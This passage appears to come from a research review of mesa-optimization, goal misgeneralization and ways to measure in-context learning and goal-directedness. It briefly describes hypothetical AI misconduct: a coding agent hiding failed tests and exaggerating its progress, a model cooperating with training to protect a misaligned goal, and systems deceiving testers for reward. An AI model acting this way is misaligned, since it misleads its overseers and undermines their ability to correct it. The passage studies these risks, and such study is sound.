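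*Nested Learning* treats architecture and optimizer as the same kind of learning system running at different speeds. An attention layer learns from tokens, and an optimizer learns from gradients. The paper describes pre-training, the long first stage of training on text, as in-context learning with the whole training set as the context, and concludes that there is no clear distinction between training and test time.

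If this is right, "inner" and "outer" are relative terms. In a system with three levels, the middle one is inner to the slowest and outer to the fastest. But two parts of the old distinction still hold. The first is that the slow level determines how the fast one learns. In a MesaNet, for example, the slow weights determine what the solver fits, and the solver's answers don't change those weights during use.

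The other is a break in the flow of information. *Nested Learning* itself says that training and use differ because nothing passes from the fastest level back to the slow ones. A chatbot may work out a customer's preferences during a conversation, but it stores none of them in its weights. If its developers later train it on the transcript, they reconnect the levels. So even without a general boundary between learning and use, a developer can still ask where the information stops.

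### Context as an implicit change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that a context affects a transformer's output in the same way as a particular change to its weights. This makes the distinction between weights and state look even weaker.

The theorem concerns an attention layer followed by a feedforward layer whose first set of weights is *W*. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for a query *x* on its own, and let δA be the amount by which the context changes that output. If the context is removed, the following change to *W* makes up for it exactly:

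ΔW = W δA A(x)ᵀ / |A(x)|²

The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, and |A(x)|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in A(x). The change has a simple, "low-rank" structure, in this case a single column multiplied by a single row.

For example, let W = [1 2], A(x) = (1, 0) and δA = (0, 1).

- With the context, the attention output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). Multiplying by *W* gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3.
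- Without the context, the attention output is (1, 0). The formula gives W δA = 2 and |A(x)|² = 1, so ΔW = 2 × [1 0] = [2 0]. The new weights are [3 2], and multiplying them by (1, 0) also gives 3.

Without the context, the original weights would have given 1. Real transformers also pass information around these layers, so in the full theorem some added constants change as well as the weights. Dherin and colleagues checked the theorem on a ten-layer transformer, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million.

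The model never performs this update, though. It runs the first calculation, and the theorem shows that a different one would have given the same result. The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random ones a network has before training, so it can't be evidence that a model has learned to learn.

Dherin and colleagues show that the implied weight changes, taken one token at a time, have the form of gradient descent. But they also note that any series of additions to the weights can be written this way if the loss is chosen to fit. By the same reasoning, a kitchen timer that subtracts one every second performs gradient descent on the time remaining. This is also a reason for caution about *Nested Learning*. Describing a component as an optimizer may help engineers design a better one, but the description alone is weak evidence that the component optimizes in any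 strict sense.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments on simple linear functions. The implied weight changes pointed in similar directions to those from fine-tuning the same weights on the same examples, and both reduced the error in similar ways.

### Why the change is not yet a lasting lesson

The formula for ΔW contains A(x), so each query needs its own weight change. Suppose a second query has the attention output (0, 1) and the context again adds (0, 1). The correct result with the context is [1 2] times (0, 2), which is 4. The weights [3 2] that worked for the first query give only 2, the same result the original weights give without the context. In general, the change computed for the first query has no effect on a query whose attention output is at right angles to the first query's.

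A lasting lesson would be a single change that also works for later questions. The weights [3 4] would answer both queries correctly. But for a third query, with the attention output (1, 1), they give 7 when the correct result is 5. The best compromise for all three, in terms of squared error, is to add 4/3 to each weight, and then every answer is wrong by 2/3. (Adding a constant 2 to the output would fix all three, but only because the context has the same effect on each query here. Attention normally adds something different each time.)

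Dherin and colleagues calculate compromises of this kind, which they call "thought patches". For a one-layer transformer trained on linear functions, a patch fitted to a few queries worked poorly on new ones. As the number of queries used for fitting rose to 100, the performance gap between old and new queries narrowed, and the patch came close to reproducing the effect of the context. A patch can therefore make a context's effect approximately permanent, but someone has to fit the patch and save it.

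*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every position in the text and to later layers. Different positions need different weight changes, so even one pass through one text doesn't correspond to a single new set of weights. The result covers only one step of generation, while a chatbot's answer may take hundreds.

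The translation also works in the other direction. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known result that a linear layer trained by gradient descent behaves exactly like its starting weights plus linear attention over every training example. In the first section's example, training on an input of 2 with an error of 4 moved *w* from 1 to 1.8. For a new input of 5, the trained model predicts 1.8 × 5 = 9. A model that kept *w* at 1 but stored the training example could calculate 1 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 × (2 × 5) and also get 9.

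One can rewrite context as weights and weights as stored examples. A distinction between training and adaptation based on what changes has to refer to what the machine actually stores, because equivalent formulas can put the change in either the weights or the context.

### Rereading a history and keeping a memory

In the 2020 dispute about inner learning, GPT-3 seemed to some people to have less room for a learning process than a recurrent network, because it carried nothing from one token to the next except the text.

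Others replied that there was no real difference. A recurrent memory is a summary of the history, usually an incomplete one, so a large enough transformer with the full history can compute anything the memory contains, though it might need more layers. On this view, the recurrent network learns step by step along the text while the transformer learns from layer to layer, and the result can be the same.

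One participant objected that this holds only with unlimited computing power, and described a game based on a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but very hard to reverse. A player might secretly choose the primes 89 and 97, announce their product, 8,633, and later have to name the primes. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody could recover them from the product in a reasonable time. A recurrent network could keep the primes in its memory, but a transformer would have only the product in its history.

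The reply was that networks are normally deterministic, so a transformer could repeat the calculation that produced the primes. If the primes were chosen at random, this works only when the random numbers used to choose them are part of the input. The transformer can then use those numbers to work out the primes again, and the objector accepted that this removed the problem. The equivalence therefore depends on the history containing everything that affected the memory.

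Another participant pointed out that, in practice, a network controls its own recurrent memory but GPT-3 did not control its history. That fairly describes a model continuing text someone else wrote, but it fits current agents less well, because much of an agent's context consists of its own reasoning, its actions and their results. For example, an agent playing the game with the primes could write them in a private file.

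A recurrent network's memory also normally has a fixed size, while a transformer's store of keys and values grows with the text, so the transformer can look up details that a fixed-size summary would have lost. In tests of recalling facts from a text, a MesaNet with a billion weights scored 42%, slightly better than other recurrent networks, but a similar transformer scored 52%.

A transformer can reread the original text only while it fits in its context. An agent that works for a week may produce far more text than that, and its notes then serve as a recurrent memory, a short summary that the agent wrote and uses in place of the history. If a note reads "don't use the backup server" and the conversation behind it is no longer available, the agent can't tell whether the server was broken or just busy that day.

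## Whether an inner optimizer must have a goal of its own

The 2019 definition requires an inner optimizer to represent its objective explicitly. Researchers have not found such an objective even in the Sokoban network, whose planning they understand fairly well. Some researchers think the definition is too strict, because a model could do harm by pursuing a goal that it doesn't store anywhere.

### Humans and the keys-and-chests maze

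Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, gave two counterexamples to the 2019 paper's definition. One is people, the paper's own main example of inner optimizers. Most of what people do, such as walking, talking or working, doesn't seem to involve scoring plans against an explicit objective. Barnett thought that a brain usually compares at most three or four alternatives before acting, and that its choices depend mostly on the rules of thumb that produce those few.

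Wei Dai replied that some people clearly search for plans that serve an objective, and gave the September 11 attackers as an example. Barnett accepted that terrorist organizations may deliberate this way, but thought that typical human behavior is different. They also disagreed about what makes an objective "explicit". Dai suggested that an objective encoded in a neural network's connections could still count. Barnett reserved the word for objectives that someone could easily extract, and predicted that extracting a consistent one from a human brain would be very difficult.

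Another commenter on Barnett's post argued that even a little explicit optimization can matter a lot, using the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol makes no plans to escape, but would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape plan. Overall, Bob is much more like Carol than Alice, but suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. That calculation doesn't apply to Bob, because he looks for a way to make all five fail at once. By this reasoning, humans are a poor counterexample, because the small part of their behavior that meets the definition may be the part that matters most for safety.

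Barnett's other counterexample is a small network that controls an agent in a maze. The agent collects keys, spends one to open each chest and earns a reward for each chest opened. In training, there are many chests and few keys, so going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same habit makes the agent collect keys that it can't use. Barnett argued that a simple feed-forward network, which has no loop, could do this by following a wall until it sees a key and then moving towards it. It would not need to search or to represent the goal of having more keys.

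Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ran a version of this experiment with a feed-forward network. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The rest had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. They varied the share of these key-rich mazes in training, then tested the agents on 256 key-rich mazes. With standard training, agents put too much effort into collecting keys when fewer than about 10% of the training mazes were key-rich.

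In a maze where a mouse should find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, the threshold was also about 10%. Agents trained on fewer exceptions tended to go to the corner instead. When the cheese was usually on a dish, exceptions in only about 1% of the training mazes were enough. A few counterexamples may not correct a wrong goal, and the number needed depends on the task.

The researchers also tried training agents more often on mazes where they had high regret, meaning that their score was far below the best possible one. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret in exactly the mazes that reveal the wrong goal. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of the training mazes were exceptions. In the keys-and-chests maze, the most flexible version worked well when a program calculated the best possible score, but it did worse than standard training when it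 had to estimate that score from the agent's best past attempts. The estimates were unreliable because agents rarely achieve high scores by chance when there are few chests.

These results show that the failure Barnett described can happen, but they don't show that it happens without search. Leela's chess network has no loop either, yet it looks ahead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured their agents' behavior, and a network that compared routes to keys could have behaved the same way.

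### Malign generalization and three levels of concern

Barnett proposed describing the problem as "malign generalization", in which a system trained for one objective does something so bad in deployment that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. The key collector is a harmless model of this. Barnett took the term from Hjalmar Wijk, who had adapted it from Paul Christiano. Christiano contrasted it with benign failures, in which a system becomes incompetent in a new situation, as when an agent gets lost in an unfamiliar maze.

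Later research more often uses the term "goal misgeneralization". Abdel Sadek and colleagues define this as learning a policy that remains capable in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal that matched the intended one in training.

In the discussion of Barnett's post, Rohin Shah distinguished three levels of concern, from the most general to the most specific:

1. The model generalizes in any harmful way.
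2. The model generalizes in a way that makes sense to describe as pursuing a goal, and that goal differs from the outer objective.
3. The model contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, which scores outcomes.

Shah thought the 2019 paper made most readers worry about explicit search, and wanted them to worry about wrong goals of any kind. One of the paper's co-authors largely agreed, and was willing to drop the claim that dangerous models are optimizers, but not the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion that selected it. Humans have goals that differ in this way, whether or not they are optimizers. The term "malign generalization" doesn't mention goals, and the co-author thought solutions would probably come from a theory of how goals work in real systems.

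The choice of level affects which solutions look promising. If the danger is an explicit search for the wrong thing, developers could use interpretability tools, which analyze a network's internal workings, to find the objective and check it. Shah pointed out that this might not work on other risky systems, including those like Bob. The regret-based training described above uses behavior and scores, so it doesn't require developers to find an objective.

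Barnett developed this point in *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), which describes a simulated spacecraft that learns to land on a pad. The pad is always red in training, and the spacecraft learns a few rules for firing its thrusters, depending on whether the red ground is to the left, to the right or directly below. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the spacecraft lands skillfully in the crater. A more capable agent could use the same kind of rules to choose between complex subroutines, such as one that searches for the fastest route to Paris. Even if each subroutine had a suitable objective, the rules could still choose the wrong subroutine.

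Evan Hubinger replied that this was still optimization, with an objective that depended on the situation. He added that interpretability tools could read a simple set of rules. Barnett compared it to telling someone to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can invent an objective that the person maximizes, but it explains no more than the instruction does. Hubinger was more concerned about agents whose objectives change through their own optimization, as human objectives seem to.

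Hubinger also doubted, though he was uncertain, that an agent could be capable enough to pose a serious risk without optimization. Barnett replied that rules which call on powerful subroutines could be very capable. But some of those subroutines search, so the example is better evidence that the misaligned part of an agent need not be a search process than that an agent can be dangerous without any search.

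### Explicit goals without search

Another option is to stop requiring search but still require an explicit objective. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski considered defining inner optimizers as models that represent a goal separately from their knowledge of the world and combine the two to choose actions. Such a model could calculate the best action directly, as the calculus formula does for the farmer's fence, without comparing candidates. A separate goal might also make the model retargetable.

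Demski's simplest reason was that a system without a represented goal doesn't have a goal in a mechanical sense, so it can't have a misaligned one.

Another reason is that a goal can connect one kind of bad behavior to others. Suppose a coding agent has learned to hide failed tests. If this is an isolated habit, we have little reason to expect its other mistakes to serve the same end. But if the agent represents the goal of making its work look finished, it may also exaggerate its progress and discourage users from checking the code. Demski thought a model might need this kind of unifying goal to become highly capable at pursuing the wrong thing.

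The last reason is about deception. If a model stores its goal separately from its knowledge, training can raise its score by improving the knowledge without changing the goal. A model that understands its training well enough might then cooperate with it to protect a goal different from the one it is being trained for.

Demski did not think these reasons were strong enough for explicitly represented goals to replace mesa-controllers as the main thing to prevent. But a definition based on such goals might still be more useful in practice, if researchers can build a theory around them or find a way to prevent them.

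### Goals as explanations of behavior

In a comment on Demski's post, Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, suggested defining inner optimizers by goal-directedness. Shimi thought Hubinger and colleagues had assumed internal search partly to avoid the problems of inferring objectives from behavior. Shimi expected very competent systems to have a fairly simple internal structure built around a goal, but not necessarily to use search, and thought systems of intermediate ability might instead be a mess of heuristics.

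Shah's definition uses the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. For example, a spectator may not know which move a strong chess program will play next, but can predict that it will beat a beginner because it plays as if it wants to win. The model's objective is the goal that makes this kind of prediction work, regardless of the model's internal structure. A bottle cap doesn't usefully qualify as having an objective, since treating it as wanting to keep the water in adds nothing to what we can predict from its shape and material.

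One difficulty is that the best explanation of an agent's behavior depends on what the observer knows. Barnett noted that "it wants more keys" is a good first model of the agent in the maze, but that someone who could see its rule for following walls would have a better model. The network would then seem to lose its goal when researchers understood it, even though it had not changed. The 2019 paper's co-author thought that goals were more than a way of interpreting behavior, because neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain.

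Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, measurements only show how well a formal model fits a system. If a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese, its goal might be that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and all of these predict the same route. If the maze has no cheese, every route serves the goal of getting cheese equally well, so a mouse that wants cheese is indistinguishable from one that wanders at random.

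Researchers can test some of these possibilities, for instance by replacing the cheese with a different food, but they can always describe the goal in more detail than their tests have covered. This is a serious problem for an exact definition, but even an approximate goal can be useful to a developer who only needs to predict whether an agent will go for keys or chests. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) go further and score goal-directedness numerically.

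### A causal definition of agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

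Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is only 0.30, so it should go right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left most of the time, the mouse should switch to left once it has had enough trials to find this out. It should also switch if they keep the original cheese placement but make the mouse slip three times out of four, because choosing left will then usually take it to the right. A mouse that adapts in both cases is responding to the effects of its actions.

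A further experiment can separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenters give out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these can identify a system's decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy.

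The result also depends on which variables the researchers include in their model. If they leave out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. So the definition still leaves some choices to the researchers, but it gives them a way to check their claims. It doesn't require search or an explicit objective, and it excludes systems, such as the rock, whose behavior is good only by accident.

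### Whether a frozen model passes the causal test

A thermostat does not pass the test by itself. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't one because its weights no longer change.

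That conclusion is right for a policy that can't adapt through its state. Suppose someone swaps the left and right buttons in a video game. A network with no memory, trained only on the original controls, will keep pressing the wrong button until someone retrains it. A recurrent network trained on many different controls could detect that "left" had moved its character right and press the other button from then on, without any change to its weights.

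*Zeva* (2026) presents a robot-control policy that keeps its weights fixed across several attempts at a task. The policy records what it saw, what it did and what changed as a result, and uses this record to choose its next actions. In *Agentic In-Context Learning*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) construct transformers with fixed weights that approximate bandit and reinforcement-learning algorithms over a limited number of steps. In this setting, a model's own actions determine what evidence enters its context.

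A frozen model can pass the test if its behavior on later attempts adapts to the effects of its earlier actions. In one sense its policy never changes, because its weights encode a single rule for turning any history into an action. But the mouse may also have a fixed way of learning from experience, and it would then fail the test too. To count the mouse as an agent, we have to look at its rule for a single trial, which changes as it learns, and we can judge the model by the same standard.

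An agent doesn't always need to experience a change to adapt to it, either. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) analyzes agents using a function that takes a change in the environment and returns the best policy. A frozen model could compute something like this function if it had information about the change. Kenton and colleagues note that experimenters can tell a human that an action now has different consequences. Experimenters could also tell a language-model agent that a command now deletes files instead of archiving them, and see whether it chooses another command.

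Even if the agent has a goal, that goal may be the user's rather than its own. A user who asked the agent to archive the files would want it to avoid the new command. To find out whether the agent also has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would have to vary both the user's request and the effects of the agent's actions, and look for an outcome that the agent pursues whatever the user asks for.

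### The safety argument premise by premise

The basic argument for concern about wrong goals has five premises:

| Premise | Does it need search? | Does it need adaptation? |
|---|---|---|
| Training selects weights according to how the model behaves in training. | No | No |
| Pursuing a different goal can earn nearly the same training score as pursuing the intended one. | No | No |
| Training sometimes produces a model that behaves as if it had the different goal. | No, though search may affect how often | No |
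| In deployment, the two goals sometimes call for different actions. | No | No, though changes of state can make this more likely |
| The model is still competent in those situations. | Not in simple cases, disputed in difficult ones | Not in simple cases, but it can help |

If all five are true, the model may competently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of the second premise. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in 4% of training mazes. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal can still be perfect in the other 96%, so its average score is at most 0.04 below the best possible. If training can stop anywhere within 0.05 of the best score, it may stop at this policy. If the goals then conflict in 90% of deployment mazes, and pursuing the wrong one lowers the score by more than 0.5 in each of those, the average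 score falls by more than 0.45.

The theorem shows that training could produce such a policy, but not how likely that is. The experiments in small mazes provide the evidence for the third premise. Search could affect the probability of such a policy if, as Hubinger and colleagues suggested, training favors compact search procedures and some wrong goals are simpler to pursue than the right one. But a wrong rule of thumb, like a wrong objective, can survive training because it scores well.

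Hubinger and Barnett disagree mainly about the fifth premise, competence. An agent may be able to solve a new maze of the same kind just by following walls and picking up visible keys. But an agent that has to run a company or avoid a security team would face situations that few fixed rules could cover, so it would probably need to plan, learn during the task or both. Showing that a model could do neither would weaken the case for severe harm but would not affect the first four premises.

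Adaptation can also correct the error. The RL² networks received their past rewards as inputs, so a similar network might discover that surplus keys earn nothing and start looking for chests. It would need to receive rewards during deployment, though, and most models don't. Without them, adaptation may only make the agent better at finding keys.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) goes further, arguing that future systems that match or exceed human abilities could learn internally represented goals that extend beyond the situations used in fine-tuning, and could act deceptively to receive higher reward. This makes Demski's requirement for an explicit goal more relevant. A key collector that only follows walls can have the wrong goal in Shah's sense, but to hide that goal from its testers, it would also need some way to work out what they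 were looking for.

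## How the definition decides what is measured

Before looking for an inner optimizer, a researcher has to decide what counts as one. One team might look inside a network for signs that it scores candidates and find none, while another sees the network's answers improve over a conversation. Both teams could be right about what they observed and still disagree about whether the network is an inner optimizer, because they define the term differently.

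Even a narrower term like in-context learning has this problem. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that some researchers measure it by giving a model a few examples of a particular task, while others measure how much better the model predicts text as the context gets longer. Testing a particular task shows what the model can learn from examples, but the result depends on which tasks the researcher chooses. Measuring prediction avoids that choice but doesn't isolate any specific behavior.

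### Five systems and four definitions

The table below applies four definitions to systems from earlier sections. "Internal search" is the 2019 definition, including the requirement of an explicit objective. "Goal-directed behavior" means that treating the system as if it had a goal helps predict what it does. The linear-attention regressor is the stack of attention layers that fits a line to the examples in its context.

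| System | Internal search | Improvement with experience | Retargetability | Goal-directed behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes, to other temperatures | Yes |
| Two-row bandit table | No | Yes | No | Yes, in its own game |
| Linear-attention regressor | Disputed | Yes | No | Weak |
| Sokoban planner | Partly | Not shown | Untested | Yes |
| Language model given examples | Not shown | Usually | Partly | Depends on the request |

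The definitions disagree about each system for a different reason:

- **Thermostat:** It steers the room towards a temperature that someone can change with a dial, but it compares no candidates and never gets better at its job.
- **Bandit table:** It uses the first result to do better on the second pull and plays as if it wanted to win, but someone would have to rewrite its rows if the payments changed.
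- **Regressor:** More examples reduce its error, but it adjusts a single line, its weights fix squared error as the measure of fit, and its own formula predicts its output better than any talk of goals.
- **Sokoban planner:** It builds routes, drops the weaker ones and delivers boxes, but nobody has found a separate objective in it or tried to swap one, and it has not been shown to learn from one level how to play the next.
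- **Language model:** Examples usually improve its answers and a new prompt gives it a new task, but that doesn't show that it compares candidates or has a goal that outlasts the request.

The thermostat is not a trained model, so it can't be an inner optimizer under any of these definitions. It is useful for comparison because a measure that scores it highly must be detecting something that doesn't require training.

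### Loss early and late in a context

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at two points in a text:

score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A score of 0.4 nats means that, on a typical text, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the context as early on.

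In models of many sizes, the score rose abruptly during training from under 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Over the same period, the models formed induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, models that had just developed these heads got better at completing "Dursleys", which had appeared before, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. When Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads in small attention-only models, the score fell almost to zero.

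The score therefore detects any use of earlier text that helps prediction, including copying. Task location alone can also account for the score. Suppose every file in a collection starts with the same 49-token heading, followed by a long series of ones and zeros. Half the files come from a machine that prints 1 with probability 0.9, and half from one that prints 1 with probability 0.1.

A model that only locates tasks has both probabilities stored in its weights. At token 50 it has seen no digits, so it gives each digit a probability of 0.5 and its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. By token 500 it has seen 450 digits and is almost certain which machine printed them. If it was the first machine, the average loss is:

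0.9 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.325

The figure is the same for the other machine. The score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, close to what Olsson and colleagues found in real models, although this model has only recognized which of two familiar machines it is seeing.

A model that learns the task could instead estimate the probability of a 1 from the digits, as (ones seen + 1) / (digits seen + 2). The table compares the two models on the familiar machines and on a new one that prints 1 with probability 0.6.

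| Machine | Model | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Locates the task | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Familiar | Learns the task | 0.693 | 0.326 | 0.367 |
| New | Locates the task | 0.693 | 0.984 | −0.291 |
| New | Learns the task | 0.693 | 0.674 | 0.019 |

If a researcher treats the score as a sign of task learning, the model that only locates tasks produces a false positive on the familiar machines. On the new machine, that model comes to assign a high probability to the 0.9 machine being the source of its input, and its predictions get worse.

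The learner's score of 0.019 is a false negative. The learner has estimated the new probability very well, but the digits are so close to random that even a model that knew the exact probability would score only 0.020. Dividing a model's score by the best possible score would correct this error, but nobody knows the best possible score for ordinary text.

A score can also stay steady while how the model works changes. Olsson and colleagues note that the loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so a model may need additional mechanisms to maintain the same gap between its losses at tokens 50 and 500.

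### Performance on unfamiliar tasks

The new machine separates the two models because it is outside their training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) did something similar with language models in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They changed the labels on examples from 16 classification datasets. When the labels were random, any accuracy above chance had to come from recognizing the task. In another version, they replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, so the model had to work out from the examples what each number meant. Models tend to associate 0 with "negative", so they reassigned the numbers at random for every prompt.

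With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level as models got larger or saw more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat chance by about 10 percentage points when given eight examples. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose with model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 examples to match the accuracy it had with ordinary labels.

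These models are old, but the method still works as a test of whether a model uses the pairing of texts and labels. It can give a false positive for task learning, because a model that can already recognize a positive review only has to learn a new name for it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this might be an advanced form of task recognition. The test can also give a false negative when the task is too hard. Accuracy with numbers as labels rose more slowly when models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, so a model that can learn new labels may still fail because it can't do the underlying task.

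A single accuracy figure can hide the difference between task recognition and task learning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that these two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. Overall accuracy could therefore stay level while one ability improves and the other declines.

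### Gains from extra computation

A researcher can also give a system more time to work on a problem without giving it any new information:

gain = performance with extra steps − performance without them

This detects whether the system can put more computation to use, as the Sokoban network can on some levels.

The one-number memory from the first section is a false positive for search, because its forecast improves each time the same reading is repeated, even though it never compares candidates. Brute-force search for the farmer's best pen is a false negative, because it has already checked every depth by the time it answers. Similarly, the shrinking gain on medium Sokoban levels late in training need not mean the network planned less.

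For language models, extra computation usually means more written reasoning, so the measure becomes less reliable as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A researcher who compared its answers with and without written steps might find little difference and wrongly conclude that the model does little computation on the problem.

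### Swapping the objective

To test for retargetability, a researcher replaces only the part of a system that seems to specify its objective. The system passes if it does about as well on the new objective as it did on the old one.

The rhyme experiment by Ma and Rui is a small version of this test that uses a rhyme sound instead of a full objective. Their best edit at the line break in Gemma-3-27B switched the rhyme in 40% to 90% of trials, depending on the pair of first lines.

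The same experiment shows that a swap can easily give a false negative. Replacing the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect, and replacing the three that attended most strongly to the rhyming word had almost none. When Ma and Rui replaced five together, 46% of the lines switched. A researcher who had edited only one head at a time would have concluded that these heads did not carry information about the rhyme.

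False positives occur when the edit changes the problem instead of the objective. For example, editing an early layer's activations at the last word of the first line is much like typing a different word into the prompt. A calculator also gives a new answer when someone types new numbers, even though it is still doing addition.

### Bits of optimization power

*Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring how small a target a system hits:

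bits = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

The formula needs a ranking of the outcomes and a way to count or weight them. Suppose a room could be at any whole number of degrees from 1 to 32, all equally likely, and its owner wants exactly 19. A thermostat that achieves this has hit one outcome in 32, which counts as 5 bits. But if the unheated room would be at 19 degrees on only one January day in 1,024, the same result counts as 10 bits. As with the guided missile, the figure depends on what we assume would have happened otherwise.

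Dovetail, an AI safety research group, gives a ball rolling into a valley as an example of optimization without an agent. If the ball could have stopped in any of 1,024 equally likely places and ends up in the lowest, it scores 10 bits. This is a false positive if the researcher is trying to detect search or a goal. A chess program gives a false negative in a position where every legal move leads to a win. It scores 0 bits however many moves it compares, because every possible outcome is as good as the one it achieves.

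The measure also doesn't show when the optimization happened, because a network that stores the best move from training gets as many bits as one that works it out during the game. *Optimisation Measures* presents evidence that seeking a general theory of optimization, like Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, is not a promising approach.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. For a single decision, their formula is:

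MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(action | situation)] − ln(1 / number of actions)

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. The policy π_β models something that pursues the goal with a level of skill set by β. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β rises it chooses the better action more reliably. E is an average over what the real system does. The formula finds the level of skill that best predicts the system, then subtracts the accuracy of a random guess from the accuracy of that prediction.

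In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and runs towards it 80% of the time. The best model also runs towards the cheese with probability 0.8, so the score is:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, because their behavior is equally predictable from the cheese.

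Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the researcher allows goals about the system's own actions. For example, a language model that always outputs its most likely token could appear to have the goal of producing that text. Researchers can avoid this false positive by restricting the possible goals to effects on the world, such as who gets the cheese.

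False negatives occur when the researcher leaves out something that matters to the system. Suppose a delivery robot is told to go left or right, each equally often, and always obeys. It scores 0 if the researcher considers only where it ends up, because it seems to have no preference, but 0.69 if the possible goals can also refer to the instruction. The same kind of omission could hide the goal-directedness of a language model that follows requests.

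The score is also lower for goals that are easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested optimal policies in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area, the policies scored lower on goal-directedness towards it, because reaching a large area is weaker evidence of trying to get there.

The score also depends on which situations the researcher tests. Where keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, assuming that an agent wants keys may predict its route as well as assuming that it wants to open chests. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from false ones, but they leave this to future work.

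### Controls for a good test

All these errors are easier to catch if the researcher first tries the measure on systems whose workings are known. The most useful test system is a memorizing baseline that behaves exactly like the system of interest. For example, the two-row bandit table behaves exactly like the program that uses Bayes' rule as long as the known arm's payout stays the same. If a measure can't distinguish the two, a high score on an unfamiliar network is no evidence that the network works like the program rather than the table.

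Researchers can also compare a network with simpler methods that might explain its results. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* cited a 2022 experiment by Garg and colleagues in which transformers learned small neural networks from examples in their context. The transformers predicted about as well as a small network trained on the same examples for 5,000 steps of gradient descent. Averaging the most similar examples could not explain this accuracy, but that doesn't show that the transformers used gradient descent.

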